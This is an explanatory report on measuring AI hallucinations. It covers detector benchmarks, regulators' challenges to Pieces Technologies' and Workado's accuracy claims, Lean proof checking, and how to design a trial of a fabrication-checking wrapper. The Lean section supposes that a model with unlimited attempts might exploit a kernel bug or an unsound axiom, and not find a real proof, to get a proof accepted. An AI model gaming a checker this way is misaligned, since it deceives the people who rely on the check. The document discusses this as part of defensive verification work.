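### One protocol for sixteen detectors

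Li and colleagues released a larger comparison in June 2026, a benchmark that gives every detector the same answers, extra samples and marking. These are the scores for detectors like those in Mittal and Mittal's study, on questions from the same trivia collection. Llama-3.2-3B alone had 1,964 test answers.

| Model | SelfCheckGPT | Perplexity | Word overlap between answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
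| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.845 | 0.831 | 0.825 | 0.791 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.920 | 0.910 | 0.759 | 0.709 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.836 | 0.757 | 0.729 | 0.715 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.826 | 0.780 | 0.760 | 0.714 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.720 | 0.788 | 0.743 | 0.702 |

The detectors rank in the same order for the first four models. For the largest model, SelfCheckGPT drops to third, but semantic entropy is last for every model. So a ranking can carry over between models when the protocol stays fixed and the sample is large, though not always.

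Results carry over less well between research groups. Janiak and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on this trivia collection, using GPT-4o-mini to mark the answers. They got 0.832 for semantic entropy and 0.789 for perplexity, whereas Li and colleagues got 0.709 and 0.910. With thousands of questions in each study, chance can't explain differences that large. Janiak and colleagues drew ten extra answers, and Li and colleagues drew five. One group counted refusals as hallucinations and the other left them out. Li and colleagues also replaced the model that judges whether two answers mean the same thing, because the usual one didn't run on their system. Any of these choices could have affected the scores, so a score for "semantic entropy" applies to one implementation of it.

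Results also conflict for SAPLMA, a 2023 detector that trains a small classifier on a model's internal activity. On RAGTruth, it scored 0.46 in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's test, which is worse than guessing, but between 0.70 and 0.78 for the four smaller models in Li and colleagues' benchmark. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used responses that experts had already annotated, while Li and colleagues had each model write its own. If other models wrote the annotated responses, the internal activity of a model reading them might reveal little about their errors.

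SAPLMA and MIND, which both classify internal activity, averaged between 0.73 and 0.78 across all 17 datasets on the four smaller models. SelfCheckGPT averaged between 0.62 and 0.70, and semantic entropy between 0.58 and 0.62. Scores differed widely between tasks. SAPLMA scored at least 0.86 when models had to choose and call software tools, but no detector scored above 0.70 on summaries of news articles.

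These scores may be slightly too high. Li and colleagues used the test set to decide whether a high score from a detector should count as high or low risk, so none of their results falls below 0.5. That rule makes a useless detector look slightly better than chance, especially on a small set such as the 33 programming problems they used for Llama-3.2-3B.

### When a detector is worth using

Three findings recur despite these disagreements. Detectors that compare repeated answers do better than guessing on short factual questions, where it is fairly clear whether two answers agree. Classifiers of internal activity score highest in both large comparisons, at least when trained on labeled examples from the same task. Methods that need little computation often score nearly as well as elaborate ones. When Li and colleagues timed detectors on four tasks, SelfCheckGPT took 441 seconds per hundred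 examples and had an average score of 0.770, while perplexity took 4.5 seconds and had an average score of 0.773.

In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's study, a detector that measured variation across ten attempts scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA, because the model was most consistent when repeating a myth. Classifiers of a model's internal activity may not transfer to other material, even when the operator has access to that activity. When the researchers trained DRIFT on HaluBench, it scored 0.80 on other HaluBench answers but 0.52 on RAGTruth. An operator should therefore test any detector, along with answer length and perplexity, on marked answers from its own system.

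Even a detector with a good AUROC leaves people with many answers to review. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the operator sets the threshold so that the detector flags 80 of the wrong ones. If the risk scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the results are as follows.

| AUROC | Answers flagged for review | Right answers among them | Wrong answers among the rest |
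|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (guessing) | 800 | 720 | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| 0.6 | 697 | 617 | 20 of 303 (6.6%) |
| 0.8 | 407 | 327 | 20 of 593 (3.4%) |
| 0.9 | 229 | 149 | 20 of 771 (2.6%) |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.8 could be useful to a company that has staff to review four answers in ten and can tolerate errors in 3.4% of the rest. But the company couldn't rely on it to promise that users will never see a fabrication. To catch 99 of the 100 wrong answers, the detector would have to flag about 884 of the 1,000 answers.

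## Two accuracy claims that regulators challenged

An operator can also estimate how often a system fails by having people review the answers that a detector flags. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises hospital patients' records, measures its errors this way. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In September 2024, the attorney general of Texas alleged that this figure was likely inaccurate. Seven months later, a federal regulator brought a similar complaint about a program that detects AI-written text. Both companies settled, so no court ruled on how much evidence an accuracy claim needs.

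### A claim that became a hundred times stronger

Pieces Technologies (2023) announced in August that its software had written more than a million summaries for over 72,000 hospital patients, with a severe hallucination rate below 0.1%. It attributed the low rate to several additions around the model, including automated prompts, an "adversarial" AI and human supervision. The company guaranteed the rate by contract, and its chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, said the company was on track for less than one severe error in a million summaries.

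The announcement's opening lines omit the word "severe" and give "a very low hallucination rate of <.001", without a percent sign. As a fraction, .001 is 0.1%, but a reader who assumes that the percent sign is missing gets a figure 100 times lower. D Magazine, a Dallas publication, made a much broader claim, reporting that just 0.1% of the summaries "have errors".

The trade news site Healthcare Dive reported that by September 2024 the company was advertising rates of under 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and under one in 100,000 for "severe" ones. These are the same number, so "critical" and "severe" may be two names for one measure. The advertised limit was 100 times lower than in 2023. The software may have improved that much, but a narrower definition or a less thorough search for errors would also have lowered the figure.

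The 2023 announcement compares the company's rate with studies in which as many as 10% of patients' medical records contained serious factual errors. The comparison is weak because the 10% is a share of whole records and measures whether they are true, while Pieces checks only whether its summaries are faithful to the record.

### Explain the metric or have it audited

The Texas Attorney General (2024) said in a press release that at least four major Texas hospitals were sending patient data to Pieces and that the company's metrics "were likely inaccurate", but gave no alternative error rate. Pieces told Healthcare Dive that the investigation included an interview and extensive documents about its metrics, calculations and supporting evidence. The attorney general's office didn't answer the site's questions about its methods. Neither account mentions investigators reading a fresh sample of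 summaries, so the case doesn't establish the true error rate.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its figure was accurate. In a statement quoted in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), Pieces complained that the attorney general's press release described a risk to the public, while the agreement dealt only with how the company reported hallucination rates.

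The agreement is an "assurance of voluntary compliance". Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024), but Pieces paid nothing. The terms last five years, but the company can ask to be released after one. Pieces must tell customers about the known or reasonably knowable risks of its products and give them the information they need to watch for patterns of inaccuracy. It must also disclose financial arrangements with anyone who endorses its products.

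*The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, a commentary by the law firm Kelley Drye, explains that when Pieces advertises a metric, it must either clearly disclose the metric's definition and method of calculation or have an outside auditor substantiate it.

A hospital would learn different things from the two options. From a disclosure, it might learn that physicians had read only 2,000 summaries, which is too few to support a claim of one in 100,000, but no outsider would have checked the company's count. An auditor would check the count, but might confirm a figure based on a definition that the hospital's own doctors would reject, so a careful buyer would want both. Whichever option Pieces chooses, it may not make unsubstantiated claims about accuracy, but Kelley Drye's summary doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

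### What "severe" can leave out

According to Kelley Drye, the settlement describes hallucination broadly, as "incorrect or misleading" output. The advertised rate therefore depends heavily on what "severe" means. Neither the company's 2023 announcement nor its published reply to the attorney general defines the word or gives the number of summaries physicians reviewed.

Pieces argued that the industry had no common system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries by risk, and that building its own had taken several years. This was a fair point. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Gaudet-Blavignac and Lovis, May 2026) still described structured methods for assessing such risks as limited, and adapted an existing method of failure analysis to fill the gap. But without a standard, it is more important for a vendor to publish its definition, because the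 buyer can't look it up anywhere else.

A failure rate can depend heavily on what counts as a failure. The table below shows this with results that Stanford University (2026) reported for MedAgentBrief, a tool that drafts hospital discharge summaries. The percentages come from feedback on 100 summaries, and the last two rows come from physicians' ratings of possible harm in the same evaluation.

| What counts as a failure | Frequency |
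|---|---|
| An omission | 25% |
| An inaccuracy | 20% |
| A hallucination | 2% |
| A physician expects moderate harm | 1 summary |
| Severe harm | None |

The one summary rated likely to cause moderate harm correctly noted that a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and was taking the oral antibiotics preventively for an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers later decided that the summary posed no risk, so the count depends on who rates the harm. The mistake was an omission, so a count of severe hallucinations would exclude it however dangerous it was. Only about 100 summaries were rated for harm, so finding no severe harm is compatible with a severe harm rate of up to about 3%.

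Some severity definitions lower the rate less. Asgari and colleagues classed 44% of the hallucinations they found in clinical notes as major, meaning they could affect a patient's care. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a 2026 study from a Japanese hospital, used the same criteria and classed 10 of 19 hallucinations as major, including five of the six fabrications. Counting only major errors would roughly halve the rate in either study. Counting only errors that injured a patient could lower it far more, because clinicians catch some errors in time and may never link others to the injuries they cause.

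Abridge, which also makes software for clinical notes, rates unsupported statements on two scales. The first has five levels of support, from directly supported by the transcript to contradicted by it. The second grades the severity of including an unsupported statement as major, moderate or minimal. If a vendor published counts for every combination, hospitals could choose their own threshold and easily see whether a "severe" rate fell because errors were moved into a milder category.

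### How many summaries people would have to read

Suppose that Pieces' later figure means one severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries. By the zero-failure bound, supporting it would take about 300,000 reviewed summaries with no severe error among them, and that assumes reviewers never miss one. If they notice only a share *d* of the severe errors, the number required is approximately

*n* = 3 ÷ (claimed rate × *d*).

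The last column of the table shows how many summaries they would need if they missed nothing but found one severe error.

| Claimed rate | No errors found, reviewers miss none | No errors found, reviewers catch four in five | One error found, reviewers miss none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (2023 claim) | 3,000 | 3,750 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 (later claim) | 300,000 | 375,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (the company's aim) | 3 million | 3.75 million | 4.7 million |

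Pieces had enough summaries to test its later claim. It had generated more than 5.4 million by September 2024, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. But reviewing them takes a long time. Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern* describes a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel in which a well-trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to label one AI-written summary. At that speed, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or a year's work for 230 people. Searching only for severe errors should be faster, but even at ten minutes per summary it would take 25 people a year. The 2023 claim would take much less work to test, since two or three people could label 3,000 summaries in a year at 92 minutes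 each.

These numbers are also valid only if errors occur independently. Pieces' first million summaries covered about 72,000 patients, or about 14 each. If the software misread an allergy on a patient's first day and repeated the mistake until discharge, all 14 summaries would contain it. In the extreme case where a patient's summaries are either all wrong or all right, 300,000 clean summaries from 21,600 patients would count as only 21,600 observations, and reviewers could not rule out an error rate as high as one in 7,200. Reviewers could avoid this problem by reading one summary per patient, but they would then need 300,000 patients.

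### Errors that the physicians never see

Pieces' procedure needs far less labour. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company selects summaries at random and has an adversarial AI compare them with the medical records. The AI flags any summary that may contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviews those and corrects any errors.

Random selection is a good start. But the physician reads only the flagged summaries, so a severe error that the AI misses never enters the count. The result is

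measured rate = true rate × share of errors flagged × share of flagged errors recognised.

If the AI flags half of the severe errors and physicians recognise 80% of those, the measured rate will be 40% of the true one. To support a claim of one severe error in 100,000 summaries, reviewers would then have to check about 750,000 randomly selected summaries and find no severe errors. If the AI flags only one severe error in twenty and physicians still recognise 80% of those, a measured rate of one in 100,000 would correspond to a true rate of one in 4,000. More careful physicians can't correct for this, because they never see the errors the AI misses.

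The company could check for missed errors by having physicians read some unflagged summaries too. But if they read 3,000 of these and found no severe errors, up to one in 1,000 unflagged summaries could still contain one, which is 100 times the advertised rate. The company could instead plant known errors and count how many the AI flags. This is cheaper, but planted errors may be easier to detect than natural ones.

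The choice of denominator can distort the rate even more. Suppose a company generates a million summaries and selects 10,000 at random, and physicians confirm five severe errors among them. The correct estimate is five in 10,000, or one in 2,000. Dividing by all million summaries would give one in 200,000. The spokesperson's description doesn't include the denominator Pieces used, so a hospital would have to ask.

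### A detector tuned for academic writing

In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, announced a complaint against a company called Workado and a proposed settlement. Workado sold a program that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as "98 percent" accurate. Independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, compared with the 50% a coin toss would score.

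This product classified texts by who wrote them and didn't check whether they were true, so it wasn't an honesty wrapper. The case is relevant because of the evidence the FTC demanded for an accuracy figure.

Workado claimed to have developed the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model's developers had trained or tuned it to classify only academic writing. The detector may therefore have been much more accurate on student essays than on the texts ordinary customers gave it. Even an honestly measured 98% on essays would have been misleading in an advertisement to people who wanted to check web pages. A hospital could make the same mistake by relying on a hallucination rate measured on short, routine admissions when its own patients have long, complicated records.

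A small test can expose a gap this large. A detector that is right 98% of the time would make five or more errors on 20 independent texts in about one of every 26,000 such tests. A detector that is right 53% of the time would make that many errors in about 99% of them. Workado could have discovered the problem in an afternoon with a few texts from outside academia, whereas testing Pieces' later claim properly would have taken years of physicians' time.

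The FTC voted 3–0 in August 2025 to approve the final order. Workado may advertise claims about the effectiveness of its AI detection products only if they aren't misleading and the company has "competent and reliable evidence" for them at the time. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and file compliance reports for four years. Each violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088.

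The timing requirement means that a company must have support for a figure before publishing it, even if a later test would confirm the number. The duty to keep evidence is also useful, as long as it covers the graded texts as well as the totals. Without the texts, nobody can check the graders' decisions or apply a different definition of an error.

### What the legal standard leaves undefined

Kelley Drye suggests that the Texas terms show what state enforcers may expect of any company selling generative AI, and recommends them as questions for prospective buyers to ask. The FTC requires "competent and reliable" evidence, but its announcements don't specify how many texts a company must test, how accurate its graders must be, or whether evidence about one version of a product supports a claim about the next. Version changes are a particular problem for claims about very rare errors. If 25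 people need a year to review 300,000 summaries, the vendor may well have replaced the model before they finish.

Hallucination claims are also harder to define than Workado's accuracy claim. Apart from mixed texts, every text given to its detector was written by either a person or a machine, so there was a right answer. Two makers of hospital software could both have good evidence for a "hallucination rate" even if one counted unsupported sentences and the other counted patients who came to harm. An order requiring evidence for their claims wouldn't by itself make the two rates comparable.

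A vendor can also avoid the problem by dropping the number, much as LexisNexis softened its marketing. Smarter Technologies bought Pieces in September 2025, and the announcement on Business Wire credits the software with "improving accuracy", but that sentence doesn't state what the accuracy is compared with. By then, the software had produced more than 10 million documents. Such a claim is harder to refute than a rate of one in 100,000, but it gives a hospital much less information. The hospital would have to ask how many summaries people had read in full, what they counted as an error and how many errors they found.

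## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

Mathematicians can rule out invalid proofs without relying on sampling. They write each proof as computer code, and a program called a proof assistant checks every step. By contrast, physicians could read 300,000 hospital summaries without finding a severe error and still be unable to promise that the next one would have none. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular proof assistant and acts as the checker in a wrapper. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the problem Lean addresses as a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally verify every result their work relies on. Language models make the bottleneck worse because they can write proofs faster than anyone can read them.

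### How Lean checks a proof

A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof. overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted*, an introduction for programmers, begins with the statement 2 = 2. A writer who doesn't have a proof yet can put the word "sorry" in its place, and Lean flags the gap.

A small program called the kernel does the checking. It has a fixed list of rules, and every step must follow by one of them from definitions, axioms (statements accepted without proof) or earlier steps. Take 2 + 2 = 4. Write S(*n*) for the number after *n*, so that 2 is S(1), 3 is S(2) and 4 is S(3). Addition has two defining rules: *n* + 0 = *n*, and *n* + S(*m*) = S(*n* + *m*). Then

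2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = S(3) = 4.

Each equals sign applies one definition, and the kernel can check these steps one at a time. An attempted proof of 2 + 2 = 5 would contain a step that no rule allows, so the kernel would reject the proof.

Nobody has to trust whatever produced the proof, so a model can guess or try a thousand approaches. If it cites a theorem it has made up, the name refers to nothing and the proof fails. A persuasive explanation in English doesn't help, because the kernel doesn't process it.

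### Why no sampling is needed

If the axioms are true and each rule leads from true statements only to true ones, then the last line of an accepted proof is true, however long the proof is. This argument covers every proof that anyone could submit. A test can't cover every case, since even 3,000 answers without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of 0.1%.

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, illustrate the difference with Sudoku. SATNet, a neural network, solved 98.3% of puzzles like those in its training data. When the puzzles had fewer digits filled in, its accuracy fell to 3.2%. The 98.3% figure was correct, but only for one kind of puzzle. A program that checks the rows, columns and boxes of a finished grid would have rejected every wrong solution in both tests. Kong and colleagues write that a certificate applies to a single answer, unlike accuracy, which describes a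 whole set of answers.

An exact checker never approves a wrong draft, however many times the model tries, so it also removes the danger that a revision loop will eventually get one approved.

### Bugs in the kernel

That zero depends on the kernel applying its rules correctly, which it failed to do in July 2026. Ramana Kumar, with help from AI, published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture holds that if you keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, you eventually reach 1. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel skipped a check on certain definitions, which made it possible to prove a contradiction. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, including that the conjecture is false. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

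Careful users also run a second, independently written kernel, usually nanoda. Nanoda also accepted Kumar's proof, but only in a week-old version. That version had a different bug from the first kernel's, and the proof happened to trigger both.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error missed by a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI had used AI to search Lean's kernel and found several more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. Those mistakes came from a deliberate search, so Paulson may still be right about proofs that people submit in earnest.

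Lean now comes with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one of them, con-leche, has a mathematical proof of its own consistency, which Claude wrote under close human supervision. The proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and bugs could remain in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. A translation of con-leche into another programming language guards against those bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November.

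A model that gets unlimited attempts might look for a bug instead of a proof. Breitner, who created con-leche, has not yet seen an AI agent try this in Lean without being asked. If current versions of several kernels accept a proof, it is better supported than nearly any proof that only people have read, and it is reasonable to treat it as correct.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A much more common problem is that the kernel checks the formal statement, which may differ from the English one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, and someone might formalise it like this:

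for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ.

This statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0. Setting *a*, *b* and *c* to 0 and *n* to 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0. A model asked to prove or refute the statement could submit that one-line refutation, and the kernel would be right to accept it. Someone who read only the label "Fermat's Last Theorem" would wrongly conclude that the theorem had been refuted. Requiring *a*, *b* and *c* to be greater than 0 fixes the statement.

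That mistake would attract attention because the theorem is famous. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is harder to notice. If the formal version covered only exponents divisible by 4, it would be true, and a proof has existed since the seventeenth century. If its conditions contradicted one another, a model could prove any conclusion from them. For example, Lean accepts a proof that every natural number below zero is prime, because there are no such numbers.

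Unproved assumptions are another way to cheat. Anyone can declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. According to Lean's reference manual, Lean's guarantee holds only if the statement has its intended meaning, the people who wrote the imported libraries were honest, and there are no unsound axioms. Comparator, a tool in Lean's package index, addresses some of these conditions. The user supplies a file containing the statement and a list of permitted axioms, the model supplies the proof in another file, and Comparator checks the proof against the statement and the permitted axioms.

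| Fault | Does the kernel catch it? | What else can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A step that doesn't follow | Yes | Not needed |
| An extra axiom | No | A list of the axioms used |
| A wrong statement or definition | No | A person who reads the formal version |
| A bug in the kernel | No | Other kernels |
| An English explanation that doesn't match the proof | No | A person who reads both |

Reading the statement can take minutes or months. Anyone who knows Lean can easily read the version of Fermat above. But the company Axiom recently announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, and AI wrote the roughly 5,600 lines of definitions that determine what its statement means. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably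 because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and therefore unprovable. That reasoning is much weaker for a new result, since nobody knows beforehand what should be provable.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors.

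About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to Xena, and the three withdrawn papers had none. This is very weak evidence that Lean works, because one sign error led to all three withdrawals, and a paper picked at random from the release would lack code about 55% of the time anyway. The better reason to trust the checked papers is how the kernel works. If someone had tried to formalise the faulty argument, the step that depended on the wrong sign would have failed. The two papers that relied on that argument would have failed too, unless they had openly assumed the missing result.

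OpenAI drew the same distinction when it warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes this warning.

A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't prove its main theorem. Of 290 results with code, Xena counts about 38 where the code doesn't state that theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls impressive, but not the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code proves the conjecture.

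For the rest, someone has to compare the formal statement with the paper. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (2026), four days after the release, that nobody had yet done this. Buzzard wrote in November that the necessary tests had still not been done systematically, though he had no reason to expect any to fail. Since the proofs are correct proofs of their formal statements, the remaining work is mostly reading, which takes far less effort than refereeing hundreds of papers.

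*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up, and finds that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean may repair or replace an argument, so a successful check doesn't show that the written argument is sound. This matters to mathematicians who want to learn the method from the written proof. The mismatch doesn't undermine the theorem, provided that the formal statement is right, because a theorem needs only one valid proof.

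There is a proof that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. No fully automatic method can therefore guarantee a faithful translation, but a mathematician can still check the translation of a particular statement.

### Harmonic's "hallucination-free" model

In July 2025, the American company Harmonic launched Aristotle, which it called "the only AI model built from the ground up to be hallucination-free". Aristotle writes proofs in Lean and had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. According to The Decoder, Harmonic claimed that formal verification eliminated the need for human review and gave a "machine-checkable guarantee of correctness".

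Others at Harmonic have stated the claim more narrowly. Eco reports that the company's chief executive, Tudor Achim, limited the guarantee to the areas of quantitative reasoning that Aristotle supports. An employee wrote in the forum discussion *Erdos problem #728 was solved more or less autonomously by AI* that a proof in Lean leaves no doubt, "assuming you have formalized the statement correctly".

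With that condition, the claim is true. If a mathematician supplies the formal statement and Aristotle returns a proof that uses only the permitted axioms and that the kernel accepts, nobody needs to review the proof. But if the user asks a question in English and the system translates it, somebody still has to review the translation. The guarantee also doesn't cover any English commentary.

An episode in November 2025 shows why the condition matters. Aristotle proved a formal version of problem 124 from the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* (2025) quotes Harmonic's co-founder, Vlad Tenev, as saying that mathematical superintelligence was "getting closer by the minute". In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a thread on Lean's discussion forum, Buzzard asked that someone first confirm the statement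 was correct. Erdős had stated the problem in three papers but left out a key condition in two of them, and without that condition the problem follows from a known result. Aristotle's proof was valid, but it solved this easier version.

Machine translation also introduces mistakes. *Euclean* (2026) describes a system that translates geometry problems into Lean. In a sample of 100 translations, Aristotle proved 25 and left 19 unresolved. Apparently, it refuted the other 56 or the researchers excluded them as false or badly translated. So more than half of the sampled statements may have been faulty, even with a perfectly reliable kernel.

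A prover can help find such faults by trying to refute the statement as well as prove it. Harmonic's paper *Aristotle* (2025) reports that the system found four false exercises in a Lean textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao and gave a counterexample to each. Trying to refute the statement wouldn't have helped with problem 124, where the unintended statement was true.

### What the guarantee requires

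Kong and colleagues recommend exact checking where the rules are strict and somebody can specify them, where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, and where mistakes have serious consequences. Mathematics fits these conditions well. A proof may take years to find, but it contains everything the kernel needs to check it. Epoch AI, which tests AI systems, relies on exact checking when it poses unsolved Erdős problems. It states each conjecture in Lean, and the model must prove either the conjecture or its negation.

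The system must also be allowed to return nothing, because a kernel guarantees that no invalid proof gets through but not that the system will find a valid one. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published solutions or partial results for 372, or 9%.

Most questions people ask a chatbot don't meet the earlier conditions. For example, Adam Kalai's birthday can't be derived from axioms. A program can compare a proposed date with a register, but this shows only that the two match. Whether a court's decision supports a lawyer's argument depends on ordinary language. As with Amazon's company policies, someone must translate that language into logic before a solver can help.

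*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested a partial check on such translations, using 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules. A model translated each rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again, and a solver tested whether the two logical versions were equivalent. Rules that failed showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning, as estimated by another model. But the researchers warn that the two versions can agree and both be wrong, for example if the first translation drops an exception and the later ones preserve the omission.

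Some parts of everyday work meet the conditions. A program can verify that a timetable has no clashes or that the lines of an invoice add up to the total, and a vendor could honestly guarantee those checks. The invoice check would not show whether the goods had arrived.

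## How to design a test that could support the claim

A proof kernel can't check whether a chatbot has invented a refund policy, so evidence about everyday systems has to come from tests. The trial below is for a hypothetical product. An online bicycle shop uses a chatbot to answer customers, and about one answer in ten contains something made up, such as a discount that doesn't exist. A supplier offers a wrapper that searches the shop's help pages, checks each draft answer against them, and passes the question to an employee if the draft fails. The supplier claims that the wrapper stops the chatbot from making things up.

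### Writing down the claim and the plan

The shop starts by turning the slogan into a sentence that a count could prove wrong:

*Of the answers that the wrapped system gives to customers' written questions in January 2027, at most 1% will contain a fabrication, and the system will answer at least 80% of the questions.*

A fabrication here is a specific statement about a product, price, order or policy that has no basis in the shop's records. The shop separately counts answers that repeat an outdated help page.

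Next, the shop fixes the exact version of the model, its settings, the wrapper's code and a copy of the help pages. The model's name alone isn't enough, because different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, as *Best Practice* (2026) warns. That guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering a model's temperature just to get steadier scores, because that changes the behaviour under test. The shop should use the setting its customers will get.

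Before collecting any answers, the shop publishes a dated plan that states the number of questions, the main comparison, the rules for discarding a question and the result that would count against the wrapper. A recent trial shows why the plan needs this much detail. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared a multi-stage system for answering questions about Korean policy reports with plain retrieval, scoring correctness from 0 to 2. On the 90 questions that the reports could answer, the multi-stage system led by 0.141 (95% interval 0.015 to 0.274). With the ten unanswerable questions included, the lead was 0.060 (−0.080 to 0.200), which is compatible with no lead. The researchers reported both figures, but they hadn't registered a main measure in advance, and a vendor in that position could have published only the first.

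### Everyday questions and adversarial ones

The everyday questions should be a random sample from the shop's chat log, with customers' personal details removed. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a test's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The shop's claim is about the wider population, so its margin of error has to account for which questions the shop happened to draw. A margin of error can't correct for the bias introduced if an employee picks questions that look interesting.

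The easiest way to keep the questions held out is to use ones that customers asked after the supplier froze the wrapper. Similarly, Khoeurn and colleagues last changed MARO's prompts and rules on 14 September 2026 and drafted the test questions two weeks later. If the supplier still needs to adjust the wrapper, it should use other questions to do so. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls tuning on the questions used for the final result one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Its rule of thumb is to use 70–80% of the available questions for tuning and save the rest, but the shop should first set aside as many test questions as its sample-size calculation requires.

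The shop also writes a set of adversarial questions, using the kinds of planted fault described for the medical tests. It reports the results for this set separately, because a combined failure rate would depend mostly on how many adversarial questions the testers wrote.

### Four systems to compare it with

The wrapped system and four alternatives answer the same everyday questions on the same days.

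| Comparison system | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| The bare model | The questions were so easy that any system would have passed. |
| The bare model with one cautionary sentence | A free change to the prompt works just as well. |
| The bare model with equal computing time | The benefit comes from extra computation, however the system spends it. |
| The bare model, declining as often as the wrapped system | The benefit comes from answering fewer questions. |

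Testers can give the bare model as much computation as the wrapped system uses by having it answer each question several times and return the most common answer, or by letting it reason for longer. The computation count has to include every hidden step. MARO's log recorded 345 model calls per 100 questions, compared with 100 for plain retrieval, but it left out about 150 drafting calls. Two simpler versions of MARO, without its planning, selection and checking stages, used less than half as many total calls as the full system and improved completeness over plain retrieval by about as much.

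The bare model doesn't have the shop's help pages, so it can't look up the return period. Much of the measured benefit may come from those pages, which a shop could paste into a prompt without buying anything. If the supplier also claims that its checker helps, the shop should test the wrapped system again with the checker switched off.

### Comparing error rates at equal coverage

The shop needs to distinguish fabrications the wrapper prevented by answering better from those it prevented by declining to answer. Suppose each system receives 1,000 questions, with the following results:

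| System | Answers given | Fabrications | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Bare model, 200 answers removed at random | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Bare model, 200 least certain answers removed | 800 | 44 | 5.5% |
| Wrapped system | 800 | 8 | 1% |

Removing the least certain answers lowers both the number of fabrications and their share, while removing answers at random lowers only the number. To find the least certain answers, the shop can ask the bare model each question five times and rank the questions by how well the answers agree. Without looking at the grades, it then removes answers from the bottom of the ranking until 800 are left.

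The relevant comparison is therefore 1% against 5.5%. If the wrapped system had fabricated in 40 of its 800 answers, its 5% rate would still have been half the bare model's, but the bare model could have achieved nearly all of that improvement by declining the same number of questions.

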